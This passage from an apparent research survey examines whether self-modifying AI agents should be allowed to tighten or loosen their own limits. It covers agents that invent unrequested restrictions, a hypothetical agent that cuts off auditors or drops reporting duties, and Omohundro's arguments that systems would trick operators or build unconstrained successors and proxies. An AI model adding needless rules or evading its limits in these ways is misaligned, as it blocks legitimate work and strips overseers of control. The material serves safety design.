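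The labels are uncertain. Two AI readers judged the summaries, and a human check of 60 items agreed with them 78 percent of the time. Chu measured the effect only on the next instance, not on a long chain of instances. On those new tasks, gpt-oss-20b invented a restriction in 2.4 percent of summaries. At that rate, if each summary were independent, an agent would have a 91 percent chance of inventing at least one restriction in 100 summaries, and a tighten-only rule would keep every restriction it invented.

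One practitioner's anecdote describes such a build-up, but it concerns a single system and has not been independently checked. According to spacebrr's *the agents were writing their own rules. we didn't ask them to* (2026), agents shared a set of prompt fragments that any of them could edit. Over 30 days they made dozens of additions, all of them constraints. After one faulty change to the code, for example, an agent added a rule against modifying the automated build and test setup without a prior decision. Each agent started with no memory of the earlier edits, so none of them saw the pattern. The post attributes it to training that rewards models for doing less, but does not test that explanation.

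Two of the agents debated whether to require a decision before every edit, and the agent that opposed this won. The system now labels each fragment as the founder's or an agent's, and requires a decision only for changes to the founder's fragments. Agents can still remove rules that other agents added, much as permissions in Zhang and Zhang's model can move beneath the user's ceiling. spacebrr reports that the labels made the build-up visible, but does not report that they ended it.

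### Automatic remedies and their costs

A designer can correct over-restriction without giving the system full freedom to move its limits, for instance by letting tightenings expire. If each one lasts 10 cycles, the threshold in the earlier example is the lowest of the last 10 estimates. It then averages 62.3 indefinitely, and the share of legitimate actions blocked stays at about 11 percent instead of reaching 23 percent after 100 cycles. If tightenings last only three cycles, the threshold averages about 66 and the share blocked is 5.7 percent.

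When a tightening expires on a schedule, the limit loosens whether or not the danger has passed. An attacker who knows the schedule can wait. A restriction that an agent adopts after a fraud in one holiday season would lapse long before the next. The operator could approve the return to the old limit in advance, but would then be judging the risk before knowing what caused the tightening. A strict tighten-only rule forbids automatic expiry, because expiry would permit actions that the current limit forbids.

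Designers can also limit strictness by setting a floor under the threshold. With a floor of 65, the example system never blocks more than 6.7 percent of legitimate actions, but random error alone would bring the threshold down to that floor within 10 cycles in 82 percent of cases. In a design like RiskGate, reaching the floor can halt the agent. Marín and Chaudhary describe a trade-off in which a floor close to the loosest setting leads to frequent stops and a floor far from it allows over-restriction. A floor also prevents the system from following good evidence that the right threshold has dropped below it.

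Another option is for the acceptance gate to accept a stricter limit only if the system still completes as many legitimate tasks as before. This would catch a rule that blocks harmless work, provided the test tasks include the kind of work it blocks. It would also reject some safeguards that are worth having. For example, an agent that asks for confirmation before each payment will finish fewer tasks unattended, so a gate that allows no loss would reject that safeguard. If the gate instead allows a 1 percent loss per revision, 40 revisions can reduce the number of completed tasks by about a third. Comparing each version with a fixed original would prevent this, but once earlier safeguards have used up the allowed loss, the gate would reject any later safeguard that causes further loss, even one the system badly needs.

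Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, leaves the limit where it is and tolerates short breaches of some constraints. An agent must never break a hard constraint, such as a ban on revealing personal data. It may break a soft one, such as a requirement to keep a professional tone, if it restores compliance within a set number of steps. The benefit can be large over a long session. If an agent complies at each step with probability *q* and recovers from a breach with probability *r*, then over *T* steps:

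P(no breaches) = *q*^*T*

P(no unrecovered breaches) ≥ 1 − *T*(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

With *q* = 0.99, *T* = 100 and *r* = 0.95, the first probability is about 37 percent and the second is at least 95 percent. The lemma assumes that breaches occur independently. In Bhardwaj's tests of seven models, recovery rates ranged from 17 to 100 percent, and at the lowest rate the formula guarantees only a 17 percent probability of success. The method also assumes that a breach does no lasting harm while it continues, which is reasonable for a badly worded message but not for a payment.

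Marín and Chaudhary objected to recovery because an attacker could provoke violations to get a limit relaxed. That cannot happen in Bhardwaj's design, because the limit stays where it is. If no automatic correction exists, the design passes the case to a person or to the software that coordinates the agents. Marín and Chaudhary would stop the agent and notify a person after any failed contract, which would also rule out automatic corrections.

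A designer might ask a second AI model to approve each loosening. Results in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* suggest that this reviewer should not be a copy of the first model. In a preregistered experiment on tasks that one agent hands to another, two copies of the same model both failed on 90 percent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further. The agents were not approving changes to limits, so the figure may not carry over exactly, but a reviewer that fails in the same cases as the first model would add little protection.

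A harder problem for any two-way rule is that a system learns little about the actions it blocks. After the purchasing agent lowers its ceiling from 100 to 80 dollars, it makes purchases between 80 and 100 dollars only if the operator approves them. Without those approvals, it gains no evidence that such purchases are safe.

Safe-exploration methods such as SafeOpt address this by enlarging the permitted set in small steps. They start from actions known to be safe and use the results to bound the risk of similar actions. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed an error rate of up to 1 percent. At the current ceiling of 80 dollars, it has enough data to be confident that the rate is at most 0.5 percent, and the designer assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points per dollar. The agent can then raise its ceiling to 85 dollars and collect data there. If the error rate there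 also proves to be at most 0.5 percent, the agent can raise the ceiling to 90 dollars.

The guarantee depends on risk changing gradually. Fraudsters might send invoices for just under 90 dollars because larger ones get a second check, and the agent would meet a sudden jump in risk that its calculation had ruled out. They might also behave well while the agent is testing a new ceiling and attack once the agent has adopted it. Safe exploration works better for limits on physical processes, which don't respond strategically, than for limits that an opponent is trying to shift.

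The method is even slower when harms are rare. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 purchases in a price range is wrong, the agent needs about 3,000 such purchases without an error, whereas one bad invoice was enough to lower the ceiling. A rule that requires this much evidence before loosening will behave much like a tighten-only rule for long periods, although it does eventually allow the ceiling to rise again.

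### A detector that tuned itself in both directions

An experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital shows how free adjustment can go wrong when the cases that matter are rare. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia, software that rewrites its own prompt to find symptoms in medical notes. The underlying model, Llama 3.1 70B, stayed fixed, so Pythia revised only its harness. It learned from 200 notes, and another 200 were used for validation. Shortness of breath appeared in 23 percent of the notes, chest pain in 12 percent and the "brain fog" of Long COVID in 3 percent.

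Pythia started with only the name of each symptom and went through seven iterations. In each, it measured sensitivity (the share of true cases it flagged) and specificity (the share of other notes it did not flag). If specificity was below target, one component analysed the false alarms and another added exclusion rules to the prompt. If sensitivity was too low, Pythia added signs of the symptom to look for. When both were too low, it worked on sensitivity first.

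For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0. At the third and sixth iterations, Pythia found no cases, yet its accuracy was 95 to 97 percent because so few notes mentioned the symptom. Exclusion rules added to reduce false alarms had also removed the true cases, and attempts to recover them destabilised the prompt further. Pythia is designed to return to the previous prompt when the score on the development notes falls, but this did not prevent the swings on the validation notes.

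The final prompts did worse than the first for all three symptoms. Cagan and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases found with the share of flags that are correct. It fell from 0.25 to 0.09 for brain fog, from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain and from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath. They write that the damage was greater for rarer symptoms. The swings in sensitivity fit that description, but the F1 scores don't, since shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost 45 percent of its score and chest pain lost only 17 percent.

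Pythia's prompt does a similar job to a detector of dangerous actions, though it is not a safety limit. If such a detector blocked everything it flagged, a prompt that flagged more would be stricter. A two-way system that behaved like Pythia on brain fog would have let every dangerous action through at two of its seven iterations. A tighten-only version could not have dropped any flags, which would have prevented that collapse, but it could have ended up flagging everything. In the experiment, an expert-compiled list of brain-fog terms did flag all the validation notes, giving it perfect sensitivity, zero specificity and an F1 score of 0.058.

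The experiment is small. At 3 percent, 200 notes contain about six cases of brain fog, so the swing from 1.0 to 0.0 depends on those few notes. All the notes came from one institution, and the experiment had no tighten-only system for comparison. The experiment is still good evidence that a system can misjudge its own revisions when it has few relevant cases to learn from. Relevant cases are often scarce for safety limits too, because the harms they guard against are supposed to be rare.

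Cagan and colleagues also tried two remedies. In the first, a guiding agent monitored the results and redirected the process whenever they failed to improve. This reduced the swings on the development notes but made Pythia fit those notes too closely. For brain fog, its F1 score was 0.47 on the development notes and 0.00 on the validation notes. The group's own web summary, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), attributes worse swings to the guiding agent, which does not match the paper's results.

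The second remedy let all seven iterations finish and then chose the prompt with the best score on the development notes. It avoided the collapse, with validation scores of 0.25, 0.72 and 0.75. Cagan and colleagues conclude that choosing afterwards works better than intervening along the way, but the guiding agent's best score for shortness of breath was also 0.75. The selector chose the first iteration for all three symptoms, so the next six did not improve Pythia's results. For brain fog, the second iteration's prompt would have scored higher, at 0.44.

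Keeping old versions and returning to the best one is a simple way to undo a bad revision, whether it made the limits too loose or too tight. A tighten-only system can restore an earlier version's wording or tools, but if that version had looser limits, the system has to keep its current limits until the operator relaxes them.

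## The case for leaving every change of limits to people

Some designs go further than a tighten-only rule. They keep the limits where the system cannot write to them, so a person has to make every change, whether it tightens or loosens them. The usual argument is that a limit the system can edit becomes one more thing for it to optimise, but this mostly applies to loosening. To justify preventing the system from tightening its limits too, supporters also need to show that adding restrictions can do harm. They can do this by arguing that adding restrictions is a form of power.

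### The guardian problem

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, ask what protects the safeguards in a system that can rewrite itself. They favour two gates for accepting a self-change. The change must maintain or improve the system's performance, and it must leave the system able to learn from later correction. The second gate will sometimes reject changes that would raise performance. If the system can edit that gate to let those changes through, a loop that keeps whatever raises performance will keep the edit. Wang and colleagues conclude that a gate the agent can loosen or delete at will is just "another object of optimization".

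They list several places to put the gate instead, including hardware, a monitor the agent cannot alter and an outside approval system. They would also accept a gate inside the system if the gate applied its test to any change to itself, though they note that every option has limits.

Chen and colleagues report a related argument from work on what its proponents call an "unfireable safety kernel". Anything that influences an agent, such as a web page or an email, can also influence a control that runs inside the agent's own process, and an agent with enough access to that process could change its own guardrails. The proponents propose running the control in a separate part of memory that the agent cannot address. The argument rests on how software works, and Chen and colleagues cite no measurement for it. It is consistent with the gap that Hossain and Mahmud noted in Dispach, where an agent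 with command-line access could bypass the configuration check.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove a version of the claim for an idealised program that can rewrite all of its own source code. For any part of the source that holds a safety rule, some sequence of workable self-changes rewrites that part. An internal evaluator that vetoes such changes cannot guarantee protection, because its code is also part of the source. Only a boundary the program has no permission to write to can preserve the rule unconditionally. The proof shows that such a sequence exists, but not that any real system is likely to follow it, so it is a better reason to avoid calling an internal rule guaranteed than to expect the rule to fail.

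*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent with a protected kernel that holds the grading code, the private test data and the credentials, none of which the agent can ever access. The kernel rejects any self-change that alters even one byte of its files. It also holds back a change whose gain looks suspiciously large until someone has reviewed it. The agent may propose new evaluators, but in the normal mode they have no effect until a person approves them. An autonomous mode replaces that approval with three automatic checks, so even this design does not leave everything to people.

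A system that cannot edit its gate may still learn what gets past it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposed changes can depend on the gate's decisions, no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This holds even if the gate decides partly by chance. The gate can therefore remain reliable only if it also rejects some real improvements.

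None of this rules out letting the agent tighten its own limits. It could submit a stricter limit to an outside program, which would apply the new limit after checking that it permits nothing the old one forbade. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly allows a critic that judges an agent to become stricter, for example by generating harder tests, but holds that the agent must not have unconstrained control over the critic's updates. The guardian problem is therefore a reason to enforce a tighten-only rule outside the agent, and rejecting the rule would require a further argument.

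### Tightening as power

Suppose the purchasing agent may buy from five approved suppliers and removes four of them from the list. Every purchase it can still make was permitted before, so a tighten-only rule allows the change. But the agent has now decided who gets all of the operator's business. If it had asked to sign an exclusive contract with the remaining supplier, somebody would have had to approve it. The agent might have done this without favouring anyone, since removing slow suppliers raises its score if the score depends on how quickly orders arrive.

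An agent could also restrict the people who oversee it. It might cite privacy to cut off an auditor's access to its logs, or escape a duty by barring itself from sending the weekly spending report. Both changes pass the subset test because they shrink the set of permitted actions. The test is sound only if withholding a permission is always safe, but some permissions exist so that people can check on the system.

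These cases are hypothetical. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for working out who controls a high-risk automated system, offers the closest support in the literature. It treats the ability to veto an action as a separate authority, and it distinguishes deciding under the current rules from changing those rules. An agent can veto a 95-dollar invoice under the current rules, but lowering its ceiling to 80 dollars changes the rule for every later invoice.

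The framework also points out that a veto blocks only one route to an action. If the agent refuses all invoices above 80 dollars, staff may start paying them by hand, perhaps with fewer checks. Tightening the agent's limit would then make the company's payments less safe.

A designer can deal with part of this problem without removing the right to tighten. The agent could be allowed to lower its spending ceiling, while only the operator could change the supplier list, access to logs and reporting duties. The designer would then have to sort the limits in advance and foresee how each might be misused. Leaving every change to people makes this unnecessary. Pu and colleagues also require self-improving systems to tell authorised changes in people's goals from unauthorised drift, which is easier when any change to a limit without the operator's approval counts as drift.

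### What frozen limits cannot do

The main objection is that when a new danger appears, a frozen limit stays the same until a person changes it. Suppose fraudsters start sending false invoices at 11 p.m., the agent pays ten of them an hour, and the operator first looks at the alerts at 8 a.m. By then the agent has paid 90. If it had detected the fraud after the first payment and been allowed to lower its ceiling, it could have stopped most of the rest.

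An agent that cannot change its own limits can still refuse a payment, refer it to the operator or stop work. But each refusal depends on the agent's judgement at that moment. The next version might judge differently, whereas a lower spending limit would bind that version too. The operator could also prepare a stricter setting in advance and let an outside monitor switch it on, which works for dangers the operator foresaw.

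Frozen safeguards can also go out of date. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that improve their own learning, cites a system called SEAR in which one saved verifier was wrong on 91 percent of the later trials it passed. The review recommends retesting safeguards for each new generation of a robot. One gate in *Masked Erosion* (2026) keeps the wording of a limit fixed by resetting a revised agent's safety text to the previous version's. Keeping the limit's effect fixed is harder, because the system it applies to keeps changing.

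Wang and colleagues make a similar point about hard constraints in general. They say these are often the safest immediate defence, but that constraining what a system does today does not ensure that people can still correct it tomorrow. In a small synthetic experiment, they let one learner train past a fixed budget and stopped another at the budget. The two were almost equally accurate (91.5 and 91.7 percent), but the first gained about 12 percent less from the same corrective training. The gains were 0.0044 and 0.0050, each with a reported uncertainty of more than 0.003, so the experiment illustrates the idea but does not establish it.

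People can also make mistakes when they first set the limits. *Infinity Machine* names the checks that its operator wrote as the main remaining risk. The agent's proposals could exploit two of these checks for a full iteration before the operator's side repaired them, and until then the kernel protected the faulty checks just as it protected the sound ones.

### How organisations divide the work

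People can keep control of every change and still use different procedures for loosening and tightening limits. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a reference model, AAM/5C, for large companies whose software agents act on their own. The agents propose actions, and a separate layer decides on them under signed policies. Five human roles and one system role write, audit and revise those policies. A change that makes a policy more permissive needs two signatures before it takes effect, while a restrictive change applies at once, with notification afterwards.

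The requirements differ because a mistaken restriction is usually easier to undo than a mistaken permission, an asymmetry that Marín and Chaudhary also rely on. Requiring two signatures for a restriction would also leave a known gap open until both people had signed.

However, restrictions that need no prior approval can accumulate and block legitimate work. AAM/5C therefore tracks availability, meaning whether legitimate work still gets through. Goujon's target is for the system to mistakenly deny fewer than 0.5 percent of legitimate actions. Above that level, an auditor recalibrates the thresholds. The target is 2 percent for administrative work but only 0.05 percent for real-time healthcare, where a wrong refusal can itself do harm. A second target requires the system to stop at least 99 percent of undesirable actions. Both targets are needed because a system could meet the first by allowing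 everything or the second by refusing everything. Goujon's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and no measurements support these design targets.

*ARC-2* (2026) proposes a similar division for the range of actions that an AI system may take. Confirmed evidence of drift narrows the range automatically, but only a human-confirmed review can widen it. A long run of good results with no adverse events only makes the system eligible for such a review, because an improvement in the measurements may not carry over to new situations.

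The kind of approval required can also depend on what the system would gain. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, requires the owner to confirm any increase in a spending limit with a fingerprint or face scan. Adding a payment address or extending an expiry date requires only an explicit confirmation on a review screen. In both cases, the software applies the change only if the owner has signed it.

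Ouroboros, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness, reserves authority in a different way. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the owner chooses one of three modes. The first blocks the agent from editing its own code. The second allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and the third allows edits to those files too, subject to review. The spending cap is kept outside the agent, which cannot raise it with its ordinary tools. Through a separate authenticated channel, the operator controls budgets and the choice of underlying model, and can send an emergency stop. A supervising program reads the stop before the agent can handle it.

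The operator does not approve each change to the agent. In a deployment called Hope, the agent's code had 1,085 self-modifying updates in 161 days, nearly seven a day, and the agent wrote 94 percent of them. A panel of AI models reviewed the proposed changes and in a recent period blocked 63.5 percent. People would have struggled to review that many code changes, but they had far fewer decisions to make about the spending cap or the mode.

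Razzhigaev and colleagues followed one long-running agent and report that it did not resist a shutdown in any recorded episode. We can infer little from one agent about how often such boundaries would fail. The researchers also warn that AI reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. This matters most in the third mode, where the agent may edit its governing files if the reviewers agree.

### How carefully people approve

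Tighten-only designs depend on people as much as designs that leave every change of limits to people, because a person has to approve every loosening. If that person approves whatever the system requests, the rule gives little protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people without a background in software supervise an AI assistant. Each of the 113 participants oversaw the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

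Yan compared three arrangements. Some participants approved or refused each action. Others saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones. The rest wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

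| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, participants who wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the screening model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

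The rules were weak mainly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they usually agreed when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. In 56 cases, the assistant requested approval for an action similar to one that participants had said, before the simulated day, it should never take. They approved 24 of these requests.

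Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which all 31 users who received the request approved. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Even so, they approved 40 percent of overreaching requests when they had to decide on every action and 67 percent when they had written standing rules. These results make the careless approver in Shi and colleagues' Progent experiment, who accepted every request, seem less far-fetched. The 67 percent covers only actions that users had chosen to be asked about, so it does not show that writing rules made people more lenient.

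The study measured approval of single actions, not of changes to standing limits. An operator might think harder about permanently raising a spending limit than about approving one purchase, but the consequences of raising the limit are also harder to foresee. The closest evidence comes from the rules participants wrote in advance. Only 10 of the 140 rules were "allow", so participants seldom gave blanket permission, yet they often approved individual actions. An operator might therefore be more careful when asked to change a limit than when asked for repeated exceptions to it, though Yan did not test this.

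Participants in the study also spent about nine seconds on each decision that an "ask" rule sent to them. Writing rules reduced the number of requests compared with approving everything, but it did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. Participants were at their screens throughout, so these times do not include the hours a request might wait for an absent operator. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, which suggests that an operator's confidence is poor evidence that the approvals are working.

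Most of what a company spends on oversight may go to staff. In Goujon's central scenario, a company with 500 software components spends about 450,000 euros a year on running and governing its agents, with 60 percent going to the people who govern them and 7 percent to the AI models. These figures are assumptions for a business case, and no company has reported such figures from using Goujon's model.

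People may also loosen a limit after long deliberation, because keeping it now puts them at a disadvantage. The AI company Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, on the reasoning that stopping would then make it fall behind. The new version also introduced risk reports and safety roadmaps, but a mixed revision like this one still counts as a loosening. A tighten-only rule for Anthropic's AI systems would not have prevented the change, because such a rule does not bind the operator. Requiring two signatures can protect against one hasty or deceived person,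 but it offers less protection when everyone who can sign is under the same competitive pressure.

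## The case that a one-way rule may not bind a system's successors

The last of the four positions is that nobody should rely on a rule that limits can only be tightened, because a system that writes its own successor may write one that the rule no longer binds. The argument predates the systems it now concerns and comes from theoretical work, much of it published between 2008 and 2016, on idealised agents that choose their own modifications. That work consists of informal arguments and proofs about simple models, with almost no measurements.

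### Why goals outlast limits

Suppose an agent has a goal, in the form of a utility function that gives every outcome a value, and a separate limit on which actions it may take. It compares two possible successors that share its goal. One may take any action in the set *A*, and the other any action in a larger set *B* that contains all of *A*. Every option open to the first is also open to the second, so:

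max over *B* of expected utility ≥ max over *A* of expected utility

If both successors choose well, the less constrained one never does worse by the agent's goal, and it does better whenever *B* contains an action that serves the goal better than every action in *A*. A successor with a different goal would usually do worse. An agent that judges successors only by its goal therefore has a reason to pass on the goal and drop the limit.

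Suppose the purchasing agent, with its ceiling of 100 dollars per purchase, has the goal of keeping a warehouse stocked as cheaply as possible. A supplier offers a batch of goods for 140 dollars. The same goods would otherwise take two orders of 85 dollars each. The agent may not buy the batch, but if nothing stops it from editing its own code, it can create a successor with a ceiling of 150 dollars, which will buy the batch and save 30 dollars. The spending ceiling does not cover the edit, because the edit costs nothing.

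Omohundro (2008) gave an early and influential version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He holds that capable systems will preserve their utility functions, since a goal is more likely to be met if later versions still pursue it, but he does not expect them to preserve barriers. If a system's operating environment prevents it from changing its own code, it has a reason to alter that environment or "to convince or trick a human operator into making the changes". He predicts that external constraints on self-improvement will lead to "an arms race of measures and countermeasures".

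Omohundro also considers a system built with a "revulsion" to editing its own machine code. The revulsion counts against making a change but doesn't remove the change's benefits, so the system will look for ways to get them without triggering the revulsion. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he suggests that the system could build a proxy agent to run the modified computation, or add a layer of interpreted code on top of its own program and change only that layer.

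These passages concern attempts to stop self-improvement altogether. A tighten-only rule leaves most self-improvement open and forbids only changes that would loosen a constraint, so a system would have fewer occasions to work around it, but the same incentive on each occasion. Omohundro does allow that an internal restriction might hold if its designers formulated it extremely carefully.

One response is to make the limit part of the agent's goal. If the agent values staying under the limit, it rates a successor that exceeds the limit poorly, and its tendency to preserve its goals protects the limit too. The goal has to cover whatever the agent builds or hires, because an agent that values "I do not spend more than 100 dollars" can still build a successor that spends more.

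In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) find it unsatisfactory to penalize an agent for deceiving its programmers or for building new agents without a shutdown button. The agent still has an incentive to do these things, so it will search for methods that the penalty's definition misses. They compare such a penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread, and they would rather find a design in which the incentive never arises. Omohundro says in his talk that a system short of storage might also delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. He thinks this is unlikely, but a safety limit that has never come into play is the kind of part he describes.

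### The subset induction

The case for a one-way rule includes a proof by induction. Let *P*₀ be the set of actions that the original system permits, and *P*ₙ the set that its *n*th successor permits. If every self-change passes the subset test, then *P*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ₙ at every step. The first successor's set therefore lies inside *P*₀, and if the *n*th successor's set lies inside *P*₀, so does the next one's. So no successor permits anything that the original forbade. The proof assumes nothing about the successors' intelligence or goals, so it would cover even a successor whose behaviour nobody could predict.

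A one-way rule binds later versions only if every successor inherits it. Suppose the fortieth version creates a forty-first that has slightly stricter spending and file limits but no rule against loosening them later. A test that compares only spending and file limits would accept it. The designer can prevent this by having the test also compare the changes each version may make to itself. The fortieth version may adopt only limits within its own, so a successor free to adopt wider ones could do something its parent could not and would fail the test.

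Programs that the system starts need the same care. A limit that they do not inherit automatically, such as OpenBSD's pledge, leaves the kind of opening that Omohundro's proxy agents would use.

The induction also holds only if every successor applies the rule correctly. If each of the 1,085 updates in the Hope deployment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of loosening the constraint and still passing the test, the chance that none would do so would be about 34 percent. If a faulty update raised the ceiling from 100 to 500 dollars, later tests would not correct the error, because its successors would compare their own ceilings with 500. An operator who also tested each version against the original limit would discover the error at the next correct test.

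Finally, the terms of the limit have to keep their meaning. Suppose a successor starts counting an order that arrives in three deliveries as three purchases. It can now spend 300 dollars on one order under a limit that still reads "100 dollars per purchase". A program that compares the old and new wording would find no difference.

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows how long an inherited change can persist. It used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent revises both a second agent and its own method of revision. Some of the practice tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which fail the usual checks. The revising agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.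 A subset test could have rejected the instruction, but only if someone had listed certificate checking as a limit.

### What an agent can prove about its successor

A cautious system might refuse to create a successor until it had proved that the successor would behave safely. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve building agents very like themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles across a floor. The simplest version of the model fails because of a result in logic, a failure they call the Löbian obstacle.

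The parent cannot check each of the successor's actions in advance, because a successor worth building will find actions that its parent did not think of. *Vingean reflection*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a chess computer whose builders could not foresee its moves but had good grounds to believe that it was playing to win. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in a report also titled *Vingean Reflection*, want an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent. The parent therefore needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will be safe.

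Suppose that parent and successor both use the same proof system, *T*, and that each takes an action only if *T* proves the action safe. The parent's reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action only if *T* proves that action safe.
2. The parent wants to conclude that the successor will take an action only if the action *is* safe.
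3. To draw that conclusion, it needs a further premise: if *T* proves an action safe, the action is safe.
4. Löb's theorem blocks the premise. For any statement φ, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only if *T* can already prove φ itself.

The parent can therefore establish the premise only for actions it can prove safe directly, and it gains no general reason to trust a successor that discovers new actions.

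Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no sufficiently strong, consistent proof system can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proved "if *T* proves φ, then φ" for some φ that it could not prove. Adding "φ is false" to *T* would give a consistent system, because *T* does not prove φ. From "φ is false" and "if *T* proves φ, then φ", the enlarged system would prove that *T* does not prove φ. This is equivalent to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

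An agent that acts only on proof would have to refuse a successor exactly as trustworthy as itself, even though *T* may be perfectly reliable and nothing here suggests that the successor is dangerous. Its designers cannot fix this by adding the assumption that everything the agent proves is true, including what it proves using that assumption, because the resulting system would be inconsistent and could prove every action safe.

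Whether a tighten-only rule runs into the obstacle depends on how the successor checks new limits. If the successor adopts a new limit whenever *T* proves the change to be a tightening, its parent cannot show in general that those changes will be tightenings. This holds even for a spending ceiling, because the parent cannot rule out that *T* is inconsistent and proves 120 to be less than 80. But if the successor just compares the two numbers, the parent can prove that the comparison routine is correct without relying on everything that *T* might prove. The obstacle therefore affects successors that use open-ended reasoning to decide what is safe. Fixed checks avoid it, but they restrict the designer to limits that a simple routine can compare.

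The simplest partial solution gives each successor a weaker proof system. A parent that uses *T* plus the assumption that *T* is reliable can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. Ten such assumptions, each added on top of the last, allow the line to continue for ten generations, after which the last agent cannot approve any successor like itself. Each generation can also prove fewer actions safe than the one before, so the range of actions it will take tends to narrow. This over-restriction results from the logic rather than from anyone's choice.

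Another approach, model polymorphism, requires a proof that an action is safe for an unspecified number of further steps. For *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Creighton (2019) interviewed Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind whose team tried to implement this approach for toy agents in a simulated world called Botworld. The team used a theorem prover, a program that helps write and check formal proofs. Kumar called the task a massive undertaking. The team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned more about what the full proof and a prototype agent would require.

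Agents that reason with probabilities may escape the obstacle, because Löb's theorem does not carry over to them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketch theorems that build on it. In one, an agent chooses its responses to every possible situation in a single calculation. If its success depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent does not really reason about later versions of itself, and Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying.

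They also consider an agent that decides on each situation as it comes. The proof then needs an extra assumption that they call "bold and unjustifiable", roughly that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other. They then try more limited assumptions. Both theorems allow ties, so an agent that was indifferent between keeping a limit and dropping it might drop it.

Demski and colleagues add that a desirable property is unlikely to persist in isolation. To show that it will persist, a designer needs to know enough about the rest of the agent, and the parts the argument relies on must persist too. This counts against expecting successors to keep a one-way rule that a designer adds to a system, regardless of how the rest of the system works.

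In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring programs that modify themselves to attach a proof to each modification. Designers could then prove properties of the whole system even though it changes as it runs. This suits a tighten-only rule because the proof could show that the new limit permits nothing the old one forbade. The proposal is easiest to apply if the program that checks the proofs never changes, because then no version has to show that a new checker is reliable. If the system could also replace the checker, the question of how one proof system can establish that another is sound would return.

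### Judging the future by the present goal

Omohundro's claim that goals preserve themselves needs conditions as well, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, an agent can rewrite its policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its utility function at every step. They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value the future:

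| Agent | Utility function that it uses to judge the future | Whether it foresees how a self-change will alter its later actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | No | Adopts a function that rates everything as perfect |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Has no preference, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

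Their example is a chess program with a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent uses the bug and then has no reason to play well. The realistic agent doesn't use it, because a successor whose utility was always 1 would win fewer games.

Under the theorem about realistic agents, if the first policy is optimal by the original utility function, every later policy will choose equally well by that function. The theorem holds for any sequence of observations, however unlikely, but only for actions that the agent itself would choose. If a malfunction made the purchasing agent pay an invoice it would have refused, the theorem would not cover what the agent did next.

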